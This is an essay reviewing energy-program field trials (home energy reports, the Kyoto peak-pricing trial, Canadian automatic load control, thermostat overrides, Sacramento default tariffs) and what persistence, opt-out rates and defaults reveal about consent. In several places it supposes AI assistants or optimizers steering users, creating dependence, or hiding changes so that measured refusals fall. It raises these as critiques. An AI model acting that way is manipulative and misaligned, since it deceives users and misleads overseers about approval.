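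Differences between homes also support the split. In homes with electric heating, the letters saved about 3 percentage points more than in other homes, and most of this extra saving remained after the residents moved out. That makes sense if people were sealing drafts, which saves little electricity in a home heated by gas. Rented homes saved about as much as others while the letters came, but no measurable saving remained after the tenant left. This may be because tenants often can't alter the building. The evidence that rented homes differ from others in this way is fairly weak.

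"Technology" here means anything that stays in the home when a family moves out, including changes that didn't involve buying anything. If a family turned down its water heater and the next family never touched the dial, the saving would count as technology. Brandon and colleagues have no record of what households spent on energy-saving purchases, but using costs from other research, they calculate that including this spending lowers the net benefits of the reports by 14 to 56%.

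These results change the interpretation of earlier studies. Allcott and Rogers had found that the letters led people to join utility programs that subsidize efficient equipment, but that this explained less than 2% of the saving. Other researchers took this as a sign that most of the saving came from habit. Allcott and Rogers were more cautious, noting that people might be buying small things such as light bulbs without claiming a rebate. Two studies of letters about water use, both co-written by Ferraro, had also been evidence for habit, because they found no significant saving after the first resident moved. Brandon and colleagues now think those samples of movers were too small to detect a saving.

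An earlier version of the study, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017), used over 250,000 homes and reported a 2.4% reduction in electricity use, of which 35 to 55% remained after the residents moved. The researchers doubted then that the letters formed habits, but their 2026 version, which uses a stricter sample, attributes nearly half of the effect to habit.

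Brandon and colleagues suggest that technology also explains why similar messages have such short-lived effects in areas where people have nothing to install. In the studies they compare, 65% of the effect on energy and water use remained a year after the messages stopped, but only 4% of the effect on behaviors such as voting and giving to charity did. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on a dozen or so estimates from fields that differ in many other ways. If it is right, an AI assistant's influence should last longest where it leaves something in place, such as a new tariff or an automatic payment.

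### Appeals and prices in Kyoto

*Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) compared two ways of asking households to use less electricity at particular hours, which letters about monthly use don't do. The randomized trial included 691 households near Kyoto, Japan. The afternoon before hot summer days and cold winter days, one group received a message asking them to use less electricity during three peak hours. A second group received a similar message, which also said that electricity in those hours would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the usual 25. A control group received neither message. All three groups had a display at home showing their use.

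Averaged over the summer, the appeals cut use in those hours by 3%, and the prices cut it by 15%. Winter was much the same. People also responded to the size of the price, cutting use by 14% at 65 cents and 17% at 105 cents. The averages hide what happened to the appeals as the season went on. Ito and colleagues divided the 15 summer days and 21 winter days into rounds of three:

| Reduction in peak hours | Appeals, summer | Appeals, winter | Prices, summer | Prices, winter |
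|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8% | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| Round 2 | 3% | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| Round 3 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 15% |
| Round 4 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 15% |
| Round 5 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| Round 6 | – | 2% | – | 16% |
| Round 7 | – | 1% | – | 15% |

Each figure could easily be off by 3 points, so the small changes between them aren't meaningful. The fall from 8% to almost zero is real habituation. The recovery after a break of about three months is also real, although the effect didn't last any longer the second time. The effect of the prices held up much better. It was weakest in the last round of the summer, in September, when Japanese households run their air conditioners less and have less to cut.

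Ito and colleagues also ran a withdrawal test, measuring electricity use in the same peak hours for three months after each treatment season. Households that had faced high prices still used about 8% less than the control group, roughly half the cut they had made when power was expensive. The result after winter is the better evidence, because these households could expect the high prices to return when they were measured in autumn.

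Households that had received only appeals showed no measurable difference after the appeals stopped, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a lasting effect. The group had only 154 households, and the typical error was about 3%, ten times as large as in the trials of home energy reports. A lasting saving of 2%, as much as those reports achieve, would have gone undetected.

New equipment doesn't seem to explain why the prices had a more lasting effect than the appeals. In a survey afterwards, about 14% of households that received appeals and 15% of those that faced high prices had bought an efficient air conditioner, compared with 6% of the control group. But only the households that had faced high prices were still saving electricity. They were also more likely to say that they used their heaters, computers and washing machines efficiently. Ito and colleagues conclude that the prices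 changed people's habits, which fits the data, but the evidence for it is self-reported.

Messages may build habits too, so the Kyoto results don't show that only prices can. Evidence from households that moved suggests that habit accounts for about half the effect of home energy reports, which are messages. Those reports came for years and covered all of a household's electricity use, while the appeals in Kyoto concerned only three hours on each of 36 days.

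### What a lasting change says about the person

A change can last after the steering stops without people approving of it. In the case of the family whose controller slowly raised the thermostat to 25°C, the thermostat stays at 25°C after the company removes the controller in September. The family may have seen its bills and decided that the savings are worth it. It may also have come to like warm rooms, or nobody may have touched the dial, or nobody may look at it any more. The meter readings are the same in every case.

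Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, list four ways an effect can outlast its cause. People form habits, they change what or how they think, their future costs change, or something else in their surroundings keeps reinforcing the behavior. Some of these are better signs than others that the steering was respectful, but none guarantees it.

Learning is the best reason for a change to last after the steering stops. Someone who shifts the laundry because power is expensive at six has a reason, and can stop when it no longer applies. That is close to the standard for non-manipulative influence in most accounts of manipulation, provided the information was true.

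Lasting savings from equipment are harder to interpret. Buying a door sweep after reading a tip is a decision, but the sweep then keeps saving energy whatever its owner thinks of it, and even after someone who never chose it moves in. Lasting savings of this kind show, at most, that someone once agreed to the change. A household's savings may even last for years although it would have paid not to receive the letters.

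Habits can help or harm people, and Ito and colleagues point out that most research on habit formation has concerned bad ones. A gambling app whose users keep opening it after the notifications stop would do very well in a withdrawal test, even if the habit harms them.

If the steering has changed what people want, a lasting effect may be worse than a temporary one. A family that came to like 25°C without agreeing to the change has lost more if the new preference lasts ten years than if it fades within months. This is the kind of influence that most worries people about AI systems, and a long-lasting effect of this kind is closer to a measure of the harm than to a defense of the steering.

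Rapid fading is just as ambiguous. It may mean that people acted only under pressure, such as passing guilt, and were relieved when it ended. But a grid operator that asks people to switch off their air conditioners for three hours in a heat wave wants them to switch them on again afterwards. If people were still cutting back on a mild October evening, they would be giving up comfort for very little benefit. So the lack of a lasting effect from the Kyoto appeals is not a failure. The decline in their effect during the summer is more troubling, because the operator was still asking people to cut back. People may have stopped believing that the need was urgent, felt that they had done their share, or stopped reading the messages.

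Ending a program can also leave people worse off than if they had never been in it. Suppose an AI assistant plans a household's electricity use for a year and then stops. If the household then pays more than the control group, it has probably forgotten how to manage without help. The term "negative persistence" is accurate for this result but leaves out the household's dependence on the assistant.

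### Extra measurements that separate the explanations

A reset can show whether families chose a setting or just forgot to change it. When the controller stops adjusting the thermostats, the company returns a random half of them to 23°C and tells those families how to change the setting. If most of those families go back up to 25°C, they want the warmer setting. If most stay at 23°C, the other half of the thermostats were probably at 25°C only because nobody had changed them.

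A family that goes back to 25°C may want the savings or may like the warmth. To find out, the company can wait for a change in the facts, such as a new tariff under which cooling costs very little, and tell a random half of the families about it. Those who wanted the savings will tend to turn the thermostat down again. If a family stays at 25°C although doing so no longer saves money, and had said in June that it would hate that temperature, then its tastes have probably changed.

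For equipment, the evaluator needs a list of what was in the home before and after, including settings such as the water heater's. For habits, the best evidence would come from following people to their new homes. Brandon and colleagues couldn't do this because their data identified homes, not residents. But their split implies that people who had received the letters should keep saving about 1% after they move, at least at first. If they don't, one of the three assumptions is wrong.

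If an effect fades quickly, the evaluator can test different reminders. One random group gets a plain notice that demand will be high from 1 to 4 p.m., and another gets the same notice with an appeal to duty or a comparison with the neighbors. If the plain notice brings the behavior back, people had mostly forgotten, but if only the second notice does, the program depends on pressure. The evaluator can also ask people, soon after they comply, whether they felt free to ignore the request.

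For an AI company, the hard part of a withdrawal test is making sure the steering has stopped. A recommender may keep using a profile it built while the feature was on, and a setting an assistant chose may stay in place until someone resets it. The company also has to keep counting people who stop using the product. If those who disliked the change leave first, counting only the remaining users will make the change look both lasting and welcome.

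## Reading opt-out rates

A low opt-out rate doesn't by itself show that people welcome a program, though operators often cite it as evidence that they do. The rate depends on what the operator counts as a refusal, and people can't refuse something they haven't noticed. If a utility reports that households let it turn down their heating 96 times in 100, some households may not have noticed the change, and the utility may have left some refusals out of the count.

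### Four different things called an opt-out

A household that objects to a thermostat program can leave it. It can also stay and decline a single event in advance, perhaps because guests are coming, or override the adjustment once the event has begun. Leaving suggests that the household dislikes the program, while an override may mean only that the house was too hot that day. Some thermostats also fail to respond to the signal because they have lost their internet connection or someone has switched off the air conditioner. These cases can look like refusals in the operator's records, even though nobody refused.

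Suppose a program enrolls 1,000 households, each with one thermostat, and schedules ten events in a summer. Fifty households leave after the fifth event, so the operator sends 9,750 signals instead of 10,000. A hundred of the remaining thermostats never respond, so 1,000 of those signals have no effect. Households decline another 250 adjustments in advance. That leaves 8,500 adjustments that start, and households override 850 of them.

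| What the operator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Households that left the program | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Events declined in advance | 250 ÷ 9,750 signals | 2.6% |
| Overrides, out of adjustments that started | 850 ÷ 8,500 | 10% |
| Overrides, out of all signals | 850 ÷ 9,750 | 8.7% |
| Thermostats that never obeyed | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Signals that did not produce a full event | 2,100 ÷ 9,750 | 22% |
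| Households that left, declined or overrode at least once | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |

All seven figures are correct. A grid operator planning for a shortage needs the 22%. Someone who wants to know how many people objected should start from the 40%, because a few households overriding every time can produce the same rate per event as many households overriding once.

Counting thermostats that don't respond to the signal can make the program look more popular, because nobody can override an adjustment that didn't happen. The override rate falls from 10% to 8.7% when the denominator includes every signal. Counting devices instead of homes can also lower the rate. If 100 homes have three devices each and households refuse control of 12 devices during an event, the rate is 4% of devices, but it could be 12% of homes if each of those devices is in a different home.

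### The Canadian automation trial

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, measured how much it matters whether a household has to act to save electricity or act to avoid saving it. They worked with a large Canadian utility and started from about 9,000 households that had joined its app. Of these, 1,661 were eligible, mainly homeowners near a large city who had electric baseboard heaters, an electric water heater or a fast car charger. The researchers randomly chose which program, if any, to offer each household.

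In the manual program, households received notices of events and had to cut their use by hand. In the second program, the utility also installed controllers so people could turn down heaters or switch off a water heater from their phones. The third program used the same controllers, but the utility operated them during events unless the household stopped it.

Events lasted three hours on weekday mornings or evenings, and a household typically had three a month over a 17-month trial. Each household had its own random schedule, so the researchers could compare it both with other homes on the same day and with itself on other days. Everyone got notices 21 hours and 2 hours before each event. In an ordinary event, households earned 1 Canadian dollar for using 10% less than the baseline, $2 for 30% less and $3 for 50% less.

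| | Manual | Phone control | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, out of those invited | 59% | 48% | 42% |
| Average cut during events | 5.3% | 4.8% | 26.3% |
| Cut on days when nobody opened the app | 2.0% | 2.0% | 21.8% |
| Cut on days when someone did | 5.6% | 5.9% | 24.6% |
| Average cut among everyone invited | 2.8% | 3.7% | 13.7% |

Automatic control cut electricity use about five times as much as either of the other programs. It also caused snapback, with use about 23% above normal in the two hours after an event. The phone controls alone made no detectable difference. Automatic control still cut use by much more than the other programs after counting the households that didn't join, some of which had agreed to join but never had the equipment successfully installed.

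Larger rewards had no detectable effect. On some evenings the utility paid $3 for a 30% cut and $6 for a 50% cut. Automatically controlled homes cut their use by 27.2% on those evenings, compared with 25.3% on ordinary ones. Homes with phone control cut theirs by 6.5%, compared with 6.0%, and homes in the manual program by 4.6%, compared with 3.9%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The test was also modest, because the reward for a 10% cut stayed at $1 and a household had to halve its use to earn the doubled payment.

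Households with automatic control could refuse a whole event with a button in the app, or override one device at a time. They kept only 4% of connected devices out of events. About 90% of these refusals were thermostat overrides during an event.

### What a 4% refusal rate can mean

The behavior of households with phone control is a good reason not to read the 4% as approval. These households had the same equipment as the automatically controlled homes and could switch off a water heater with two taps. Most of them rarely cut their use by much, even though doing so would have earned them money. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the time, effort and attention that responding takes, not to a dislike of saving. If two taps are too much trouble for someone who would like to earn $2, they may also be too much trouble for someone who mildly dislikes a colder room. In both programs, most households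 stayed with the default.

The refusal rate combines three things:

refusal rate = share who notice × share of those who object × share of objectors who act

If everyone notices an event and everyone who objects opts out, an opt-out rate of 4% means that 4% object. The rate is also 4% if half the people notice the event, 20% of those who notice object, and 40% of the objectors opt out (50% × 20% × 40%).

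The trial gives only partial evidence on which is closer to the truth. Automatically controlled homes cut their use by about 22% even on days when nobody opened the app, so the program clearly didn't depend on attention. But some of those people may still have read the notice on their phone without tapping it. In a survey at the end, the researchers asked how often taking part in "the events you noticed" had been worth it, wording that allows for people having missed some.

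A good defense of the program is that these households had actively accepted an offer that described the equipment and the events. The notices reminded them that the utility would adjust their devices, and the households earned money without doing anything. Someone who joins an automatic program to stop thinking about electricity gets what they wanted when they don't think about it. Bailey and colleagues also point out that the offer of automatic control was nearly as popular as the offer of phone control, which suggests that people didn't find automatic control especially unpleasant.

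The reply is convincing for this trial, but mainly because the households chose to join. The 4% refusal rate adds fairly little evidence. If the utility had enrolled the same households without asking, they might have refused just as rarely, and the low rate would then be much weaker evidence of approval.

It is also hard to tell why refusals were concentrated at thermostats. People feel a cold room, but probably don't notice that a water heater is off while the tank is still hot. If that is the reason, the low number of refusals for water heaters means people didn't mind the control. However, thermostats are the easiest devices to override, because anyone can adjust one on the wall, while stopping control of a water heater takes the app or a walk to the controller. Homes with baseboard heaters may also have several thermostats, so thermostats could have been the most common device.

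### Why reported override rates vary

Studies of air conditioning usually find higher rates than the Canadian trial did. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) used data from 6,389 thermostats across North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the override rate was 12.9%. Bourg and colleagues reported a rate of 14.8% for California. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found a rate of 35% in data that owners of ecobee thermostats had chosen to share.

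Part of this variation probably comes from the weather and the events. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended especially on how often people normally changed their thermostats, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and people's earlier experience of such programs. People also react faster when they are more uncomfortable. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which modeled data from 27,764 thermostats, found that people who changed a setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who changed it by 8°F took about 15. An override is therefore fairly good evidence that someone was at home and uncomfortable, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of comfort, since the house may have been empty.

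Override rates also don't measure how much of the reduction a program loses. Sarran and colleagues found that the lost share was of the same order as the override rate. In *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*, Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein (2022) studied 403 thermostats in Southern California Edison's 2019 program. They estimated, by contrast, that overrides halved the cooling savings, although only about 15% of participants overrode each event. In the last hour of an event, overrides left cooling use higher than if nobody had taken part. Overrides also reduced, from 34% to 25%, the share of the program's capacity that planners could count on.

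The 15% of homes that override can cancel half the savings only if they use more power than they would have without the event. Suppose 100 homes would each save 0.6 kW, or 60 kW in total. If 15 override and return to normal use, the other 85 still save 51 kW. The total falls to 30 kW only if each overriding home uses 1.4 kW more than normal. An air conditioner can use that much extra for a while as it catches up, especially if its owner sets a lower temperature than before. The people who override are also likely to be those whose homes need the most cooling and would have saved the most. If so, the 15% includes many of the people for whom the event was hardest.

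### A field test in 63 California homes

Bourg and colleagues ran 54 events in 63 homes with 75 thermostats of two brands between 2023 and 2025. For each event, they recorded whether the thermostat completed it, rejected the signal at the start, began the event but stopped early, or didn't respond. California utilities' evaluations generally don't include this information.

Many rejections resulted from a thermostat's settings rather than a decision about the event. Thermostats of the second brand rejected a signal only when they weren't in cooling mode, for instance because they were off. The first brand had a "hold" feature that fixed the temperature permanently and blocked automatic changes. Most owners who used it had received the thermostat shortly before the tests and were operating it by hand, like an old one. The researchers sent them instructions and a video on how to allow automatic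 control. On hotter days, rejections fell, while the share of people who overrode an event by stopping it early stayed about the same. An operator that counted rejections and overrides together would wrongly conclude that people object less in hot weather.

Precooling is supposed to make events more comfortable, and earlier evaluations had claimed that it reduces overrides. Bourg and colleagues found no direct comparison to support this, so they ran events with and without precooling on the second brand's thermostats. With precooling, fewer thermostats completed the event and slightly more people overrode it. In interviews, participants said they were more sensitive to temperature after precooling, and one mentioned an unusually large swing. But the difference in overrides was small, and only nine participants gave interviews, so a larger study could easily find otherwise.

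To follow the price of electricity more closely, the controller in a spring 2025 test sent a new setting every hour, so people could get up to seven notices during one event. Rejections reached their highest level of any test, and no thermostat completed every signal on any day. Bourg and colleagues think the repeated notices wore out people's patience. They may be right, but the test lasted two weeks and had no comparison group that got the same settings with fewer notices.

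If frequent notices do increase refusals, an operator can lower its refusal rate by sending fewer notices. None of the interviewees with the first brand had seen the notices in the app or on the device, so the fact that they didn't override an event is almost no evidence that they approved of it.

### Removing the people who refuse

Bourg and colleagues point out that utilities routinely remove participants who often override events or save little. This is reasonable for the utility, since it is paying for reductions it doesn't get. But removing these participants also lowers the reported override rate without making anyone more comfortable.

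In the invented program, suppose 50 households took part in all ten events and each overrode eight. They account for 400 of the 850 overrides. If the operator removes these households before the next summer and everyone else behaves as before, 450 overrides remain out of 8,000 adjustments, and the rate falls from 10% to 5.6%.

The effect is this large only if the same people keep overriding events, which they seem to do, at least to some extent. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) analyzed about 5,000 American households and found that a history of overrides was an important predictor of how people responded to later events. A program that has removed frequent refusers every spring for ten years may therefore have a very low override rate mostly because of who remains in it.

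Operators can also prevent overrides. One of the two brands in the California test lets an operator block them, but Bourg and colleagues didn't use this feature, so all their participants could override at any time. In Colorado, a utility locked customers' thermostats during a heat wave in 2022. An override rate of zero from such an event would not measure approval.

AI companies can get the same result without removing anyone. If a company reports that 3% of active users have switched a feature off, the figure leaves out everyone who disliked the feature enough to stop using the product.

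### When people override their own plans

People also override settings that they chose themselves. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, analyzed two experiments with 1,385 California households, half of which were randomly offered a free smart thermostat. Engineers had predicted that the thermostats would save 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. Over 18 months, the households with thermostats used 0.09% less electricity and 1.70% more gas, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The gas result is more informative because it clearly rules out the predicted saving.

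Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest why. Almost everyone programmed a schedule, and the typical settings were close to what the US Department of Energy recommends. But households overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households that programmed more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group. Those households may differ in other ways, so the programming may not have caused the difference, but the comparison fits the explanation that the overrides undid the savings.

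These overrides show that people will adjust a thermostat often if it is easy and they are uncomfortable. That counts somewhat in favor of the Canadian program, because more people would probably have turned the heat back up if its events had made homes badly uncomfortable. The overrides are not evidence of how people feel about demand response, since they had nothing to do with a utility's events.

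An override doesn't necessarily mean the steering was illegitimate. A person can sincerely want to save energy when programming the schedule on Sunday, and just as sincerely want a warmer room on Wednesday night. An assistant that treated every override as a rejection of the plan would soon abandon a plan its user still wanted, but ignoring overrides to keep to the plan would be worse, because it would leave the person cold.

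### Who refused home energy reports

Even a very low refusal rate can contain useful information about who objects. In *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology*, Costa and Kahn (2010) studied home energy reports that a California utility began sending to about 35,000 households in 2008. Households could cancel the reports by phone, email or post. Only 2% did, although 36% of surveyed households disliked the reports or were indifferent to them.

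Costa and Kahn matched the households to voter registration records and found that people registered with liberal parties were 15% less likely to cancel the reports than those registered with conservative ones. Households that used more electricity than their neighbors were 65% more likely to cancel. Because so few people canceled, these differences amount to only about 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. Liberals also responded more to the reports, cutting their electricity use by 2.4% compared with 1.7% for conservatives.

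The higher opt-out rate among heavy users matters for judging whether the reports put pressure on people. These households received the least flattering comparisons and were also more likely to dislike the reports or call them useless. Some may have found the comparison unfair, while others may have understood it but not wanted to hear it. The utility can't tell which from the cancellation records, but it can use them to identify households to ask.

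Cancellation rates that differ between groups also distort later surveys. Because only 2% canceled, the effect is negligible here. If 30% had canceled, most of them heavy users, a survey of the remaining readers would greatly understate how much the reports bothered people.

### What an informative measure needs

Four additions would make a refusal rate much better evidence of what people think.

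1. **A known cost of refusing.** The operator should record how many steps a refusal takes and how much money the person loses by it. Better still, it can vary the effort at random. Suppose everyone gets the same notice, but for half of them it includes a button to skip the event, while the others have to find the button in a menu. If 12% refuse with the easy button and 4% with the menu, then about two-thirds of the people willing to refuse gave up or never tried because of the menu.
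2. **Awareness.** The day after an event, the operator can ask a random sample whether there was one. It should put the same question to people who had no event, because some will guess. If 60% of the first group say yes and 20% of the second do, about half of the first group really knew. A refusal rate of 4% overall is then 8% among those who knew.
3. **Everyone who started.** The denominator should include people who left the program and people the operator removed. Households that moved away and devices that stopped responding belong in separate columns, since neither is a refusal.
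4. **Reasons.** One short question at the moment of refusal can separate "too hot" from "I didn't know about this" and "I want to leave the program". The operator should also ask some of the people who didn't refuse, because they may have objected and found it too much trouble to act.

Awareness is the most important of these when refusals lower an optimizer's score. If overrides fall because a controller has moved its changes to three in the morning, a survey that finds awareness has also fallen would reveal the reason.

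## Judging enrollment by default

Asking people whether they noticed an event shows how many of those who stayed silent had something to object to, but not whether they would have joined the program if asked first. An experiment at the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) comes close to answering that second question. The utility offered new electricity prices to some households and moved others onto the same prices unless they objected. About a fifth of the households that received the offer signed up, while nearly all of those moved by default stayed.

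### The Sacramento experiment

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the trial, which ran from 2011 to 2013. SMUD excluded households that had solar panels, received medical assistance or were already in an air-conditioning program, which left about 174,000 eligible. It randomly assigned these households to a plan and a way of joining it, or to a control group that was told nothing and stayed on the standard rate.

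Both plans applied only from June to September. The time-of-use plan charged 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on weekdays. The critical-peak plan charged 75 cents in those hours, but only on 12 event days each summer, which SMUD announced at least a day ahead. A home drawing 2.5 kW through a three-hour event would pay about $5.60, compared with at most $1.40 on the standard rate. In return, both plans charged slightly less than the standard rate at all other times.

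SMUD put much more effort into recruiting the households that had to sign up. It mailed them two packets and postcards, left hangers on their front doors, and ran a two-month phone campaign with calls going out almost daily. The households enrolled by default got one packet and a reminder postcard. SMUD had expected 10 to 15% of the first group to sign up and about half of the default group to leave.

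| | Critical-peak, offered | Critical-peak, default | Time-of-use, offered | Time-of-use, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households assigned | 9,190 | 846 | 12,735 | 2,407 |
| On the plan, June 2012 | 20.1% | 96.0% | 19.3% | 97.9% |
| On the plan, September 2013 | 18.9% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 92.6% |
| Cut per household assigned, event days | 0.129 kW | 0.305 kW | 0.091 kW | 0.130 kW |
| Cut per household assigned, other weekdays | 0.029 kW | 0.094 kW | 0.054 kW | 0.100 kW |
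| Cut per household enrolled, event days | 0.658 kW | 0.330 kW | 0.480 kW | 0.136 kW |
| Cut per household enrolled, other weekdays | 0.146 kW | 0.101 kW | 0.287 kW | 0.105 kW |

The cuts were measured from 4 to 7 p.m., and the percentages exclude households that moved. Time-of-use customers paid their usual 27 cents even on event days, which were the hottest days. Households that chose a plan cut their use much more than the average household placed on the same plan by default. But the default enrolled almost five times as many households, so it produced the larger cut per household assigned.

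### Isolating the passive households

The default group contains people who would have signed up anyway and people who wouldn't have, and no record tells them apart. Random assignment makes it possible to work out how many there are of each. For the critical-peak plan the steps are:

1. When SMUD offered the plan, 20.1% of households signed up. Chance alone decided who got the offer, so about 20.1% of the default group would have signed up too. Call them joiners.
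2. When SMUD enrolled people by default, 4.0% had left by the time the prices began. Call them leavers.
3. The remaining 75.9% (96.0 − 20.1) stayed when enrolled but would not have signed up. These are the passive households.

The same subtraction gives 78.6% for the time-of-use plan. More households dropped out during the two summers, and by September 2013 the passive share was 70.5% on the critical-peak plan and 74.5% on the time-of-use plan, which is where the figure of more than 70% comes from.

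The passive households' response to the prices follows from one more subtraction. Joiners are on the plan in both groups and leavers in neither, so only the passive households can account for the difference between the groups:

0.305 − 0.129 = 0.176 kW per household assigned

0.176 ÷ 0.759 = 0.23 kW per passive household

Dividing by the September 2013 share of 70.5% gives 0.25 kW instead. Fowlie and colleagues, who track enrollment throughout, estimate 0.242 kW, or about 10% of what these homes would have used. The default group was small, so the 95% range runs from about 0.14 to 0.35 kW. Passive households cut much less than joiners did, but they supplied 58% of the default group's total cut (0.176 of 0.305 kW).

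On the time-of-use plan, the calculation for ordinary weekdays is (0.100 − 0.054) ÷ 0.786 = 0.059 kW, which matches the published estimate. On the hottest days the estimate is 0.051 kW, which is barely statistically distinguishable from zero.

The method assumes that no household would sign up for a plan when offered it but leave the same plan if enrolled by default, which seems safe. It also assumes that the recruitment campaign didn't lead people to save electricity, and that households willing to sign up behave the same whether they sign up or are enrolled by default. The last two assumptions can be checked against another group of households, who signed up for time-of-use prices that would not start until 2014 and still cut their use by about 0.09 kW on event days before then. Some of them wrongly believed they were already on the plan. If signing up makes people save more, passive households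 actually cut more than the estimate, by up to about 0.02 kW on the time-of-use plan.

An AI company could run the same test on any feature it wants to turn on for everyone. It would start one random group with the feature off and another with it on, and let both groups change the setting. The test also allows more honest reporting of enrollment. SMUD could have said that 20% of customers would choose the plan, 76% would not sign up but stay if enrolled, and 4% refuse, instead of saying that 96% take part.

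### Why so many households did nothing

The passive households may have disliked the plan but found it too much trouble to leave. If so, the amount of money at stake should have affected who switched. Fowlie and colleagues used each household's 2011 meter readings to calculate what it would have gained or lost on each plan without changing its habits. About half of households would have saved on the critical-peak plan and a third on the time-of-use plan. Households with the most to gain should therefore have joined most often, and those with the most to lose should have left most often.

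Expected savings had little effect on households' choices. An extra dollar of expected gain raised the chance of accepting the time-of-use offer by about 0.03 percentage points, and slightly lowered the chance of staying on the critical-peak plan by default. Of the households that left the critical-peak plan, 48% would have saved money by staying. When the researchers fitted a model in which only switching costs hold people back, it needed implausibly large costs for an exit that took a phone call, a text or an email. For the default group, it produced negative costs, which would mean that people enjoyed switching.

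This strengthens the case for the default, because switching costs are the explanation most at odds with consent. If they explained why people stayed, it would mean that people had weighed the plan, disliked it and stayed only because leaving was a nuisance.

Procrastination would be nearly as bad, since it would mean that people had intended to leave. The trial partly tests for it, because households invited to opt in had to accept by June 1, 2012, while those enrolled by default could leave at any time. A deadline should push procrastinators with something to gain to act, so if procrastination mattered, expected gains should predict signing up better than they predict staying by default. They did so slightly on the time-of-use plan, but there was no detectable difference on the critical-peak plan. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that procrastination may have contributed but can't be the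 whole explanation.

They favor inattention as the explanation. Someone who never compares the plans won't respond to the gains, and not comparing them can be sensible because the gains are small. Assuming no change in habits, they estimate that working out the better plan was worth only $3 to $14 on average over the two years. Including the bill savings from using less at the peak raises this to as much as $31 for households with the offer, but that figure leaves out the discomfort of using less.

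An earlier version of the paper (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) has more direct evidence. On the critical-peak plan, 54% of joiners and 52% of leavers had already set up an online account with the utility, where they could look up their electricity use, compared with only 42% of passive households. In a survey after the trial, about 85% of respondents who had signed up understood the prices they were paying, compared with 60% of those enrolled by default. If joiners in the default group understood their prices as well as other joiners did, only about 54% of passive households understood theirs.

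Customers who overlooked the choice of plan could still notice the prices afterwards. Everyone offered or enrolled in a plan could have a display showing the current price, and customers on the critical-peak plan got a notice before each event. Even so, passive households with an online account cut their use by about 0.39 kW on event days, while those without one cut it by about 0.15 kW. Some people seem to have learned about the plan from a higher bill, since customers whose bills had risen by more than 20% in the first summer made significantly larger cuts in the second.

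If inattention is the right explanation, most of these households never made a decision, so staying on the plan shows neither agreement nor refusal. The small stakes can make it acceptable to enroll them without asking, even though their silence isn't consent.

Fowlie and colleagues can't rule out that people took the default as a recommendation. SMUD is unusually well regarded, and a customer who thinks the utility probably knows best has at least delegated the decision. Delegation is closer to consent than inattention is, but only if the utility chose the plan for the customer's sake. If trust kept people enrolled, a less trusted company may see many more of them leave.

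Finally, the default may have created the preference, if people who had no opinion about electricity plans tried one and came to like it. The 2017 version gives this idea more weight than the later one does, and some of the evidence fits. On event days, passive households cut their use by 0.186 kW in the first summer and 0.310 kW in the second, while the joiners' cut shrank. In the survey, almost 90% of customers on the new plans were satisfied, whether or not they had signed up, compared with 80% of the control group on the standard rate. But only 26% of the default group's customers answered, and some may have been pleased with the free display. The passive households may also have cut more in the second summer because they had come to understand the plan, whether or not they liked it.

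Approval of this kind would be sincere, but it comes after the fact, like the August approval of the family whose thermostat rose gradually to 25°C. An operator can cite it as a reason to continue the program, but not as permission to have started it.

### The case for defaults

Every customer has to be on some tariff, and hardly anyone chose the old flat price either. The experiment strengthens this argument because the three-quarters of households that stayed on the new plan would also have stayed on the old one. Their silence is therefore no better evidence that they wanted flat prices than that they wanted time-varying ones. A critic who objects to moving them without consent has to explain why leaving them on the flat price respects their wishes any better.

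The default also produces much larger benefits. On the critical-peak plan, it cut electricity use per assigned household by 2.4 times as much as the offer did. Extending the results to all of SMUD's residential customers for ten years, Fowlie and colleagues estimate net benefits to the utility of $55.4 million from the critical-peak default and $8.4 million from the offer. For time-of-use prices, they estimate a gain of $23.0 million from the default and a loss of $0.5 million from the offer, partly because recruiting people one by one is expensive. *Behavioral Considerations for Effective Time-Varying Electricity Prices* (2017) likewise calls the usual opt-in system unfortunate and a default of time-varying prices "far better".

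Leaving was also easy. Customers could return to the standard rate at any time, and everything SMUD sent them explained how. About one in ten had left the critical-peak plan by the end. The trial did not allow customers who left to rejoin.

### The case against

If an operator can get either 20% or 96% of people onto the same plan by changing what happens when they do nothing, the enrollment figure mostly reflects the operator's choice of default. Flat prices were a default too, but that shows only that people hadn't consented to the old arrangement either.

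The operator also picks the default, for its own reasons. SMUD's *2017 Final Rate Resolution*, which led to default time-of-day prices for the whole city, lists among its reasons for the rate changes meeting the utility's financial targets, matching prices to costs, and giving customers more control over their bills. None of this is sinister, and SMUD is publicly owned. But a system scored on megawatts of demand reduction would choose the critical-peak default whether or not it suited the households, and it could choose a different default for each household.

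The defense that the stakes are small also gets weaker as defaults multiply. A default plan that costs a household $3 a month may not be worth an evening to study. Ten such defaults, from ten services or one AI assistant, cost the household $30 a month, though each may still not be worth checking on its own.

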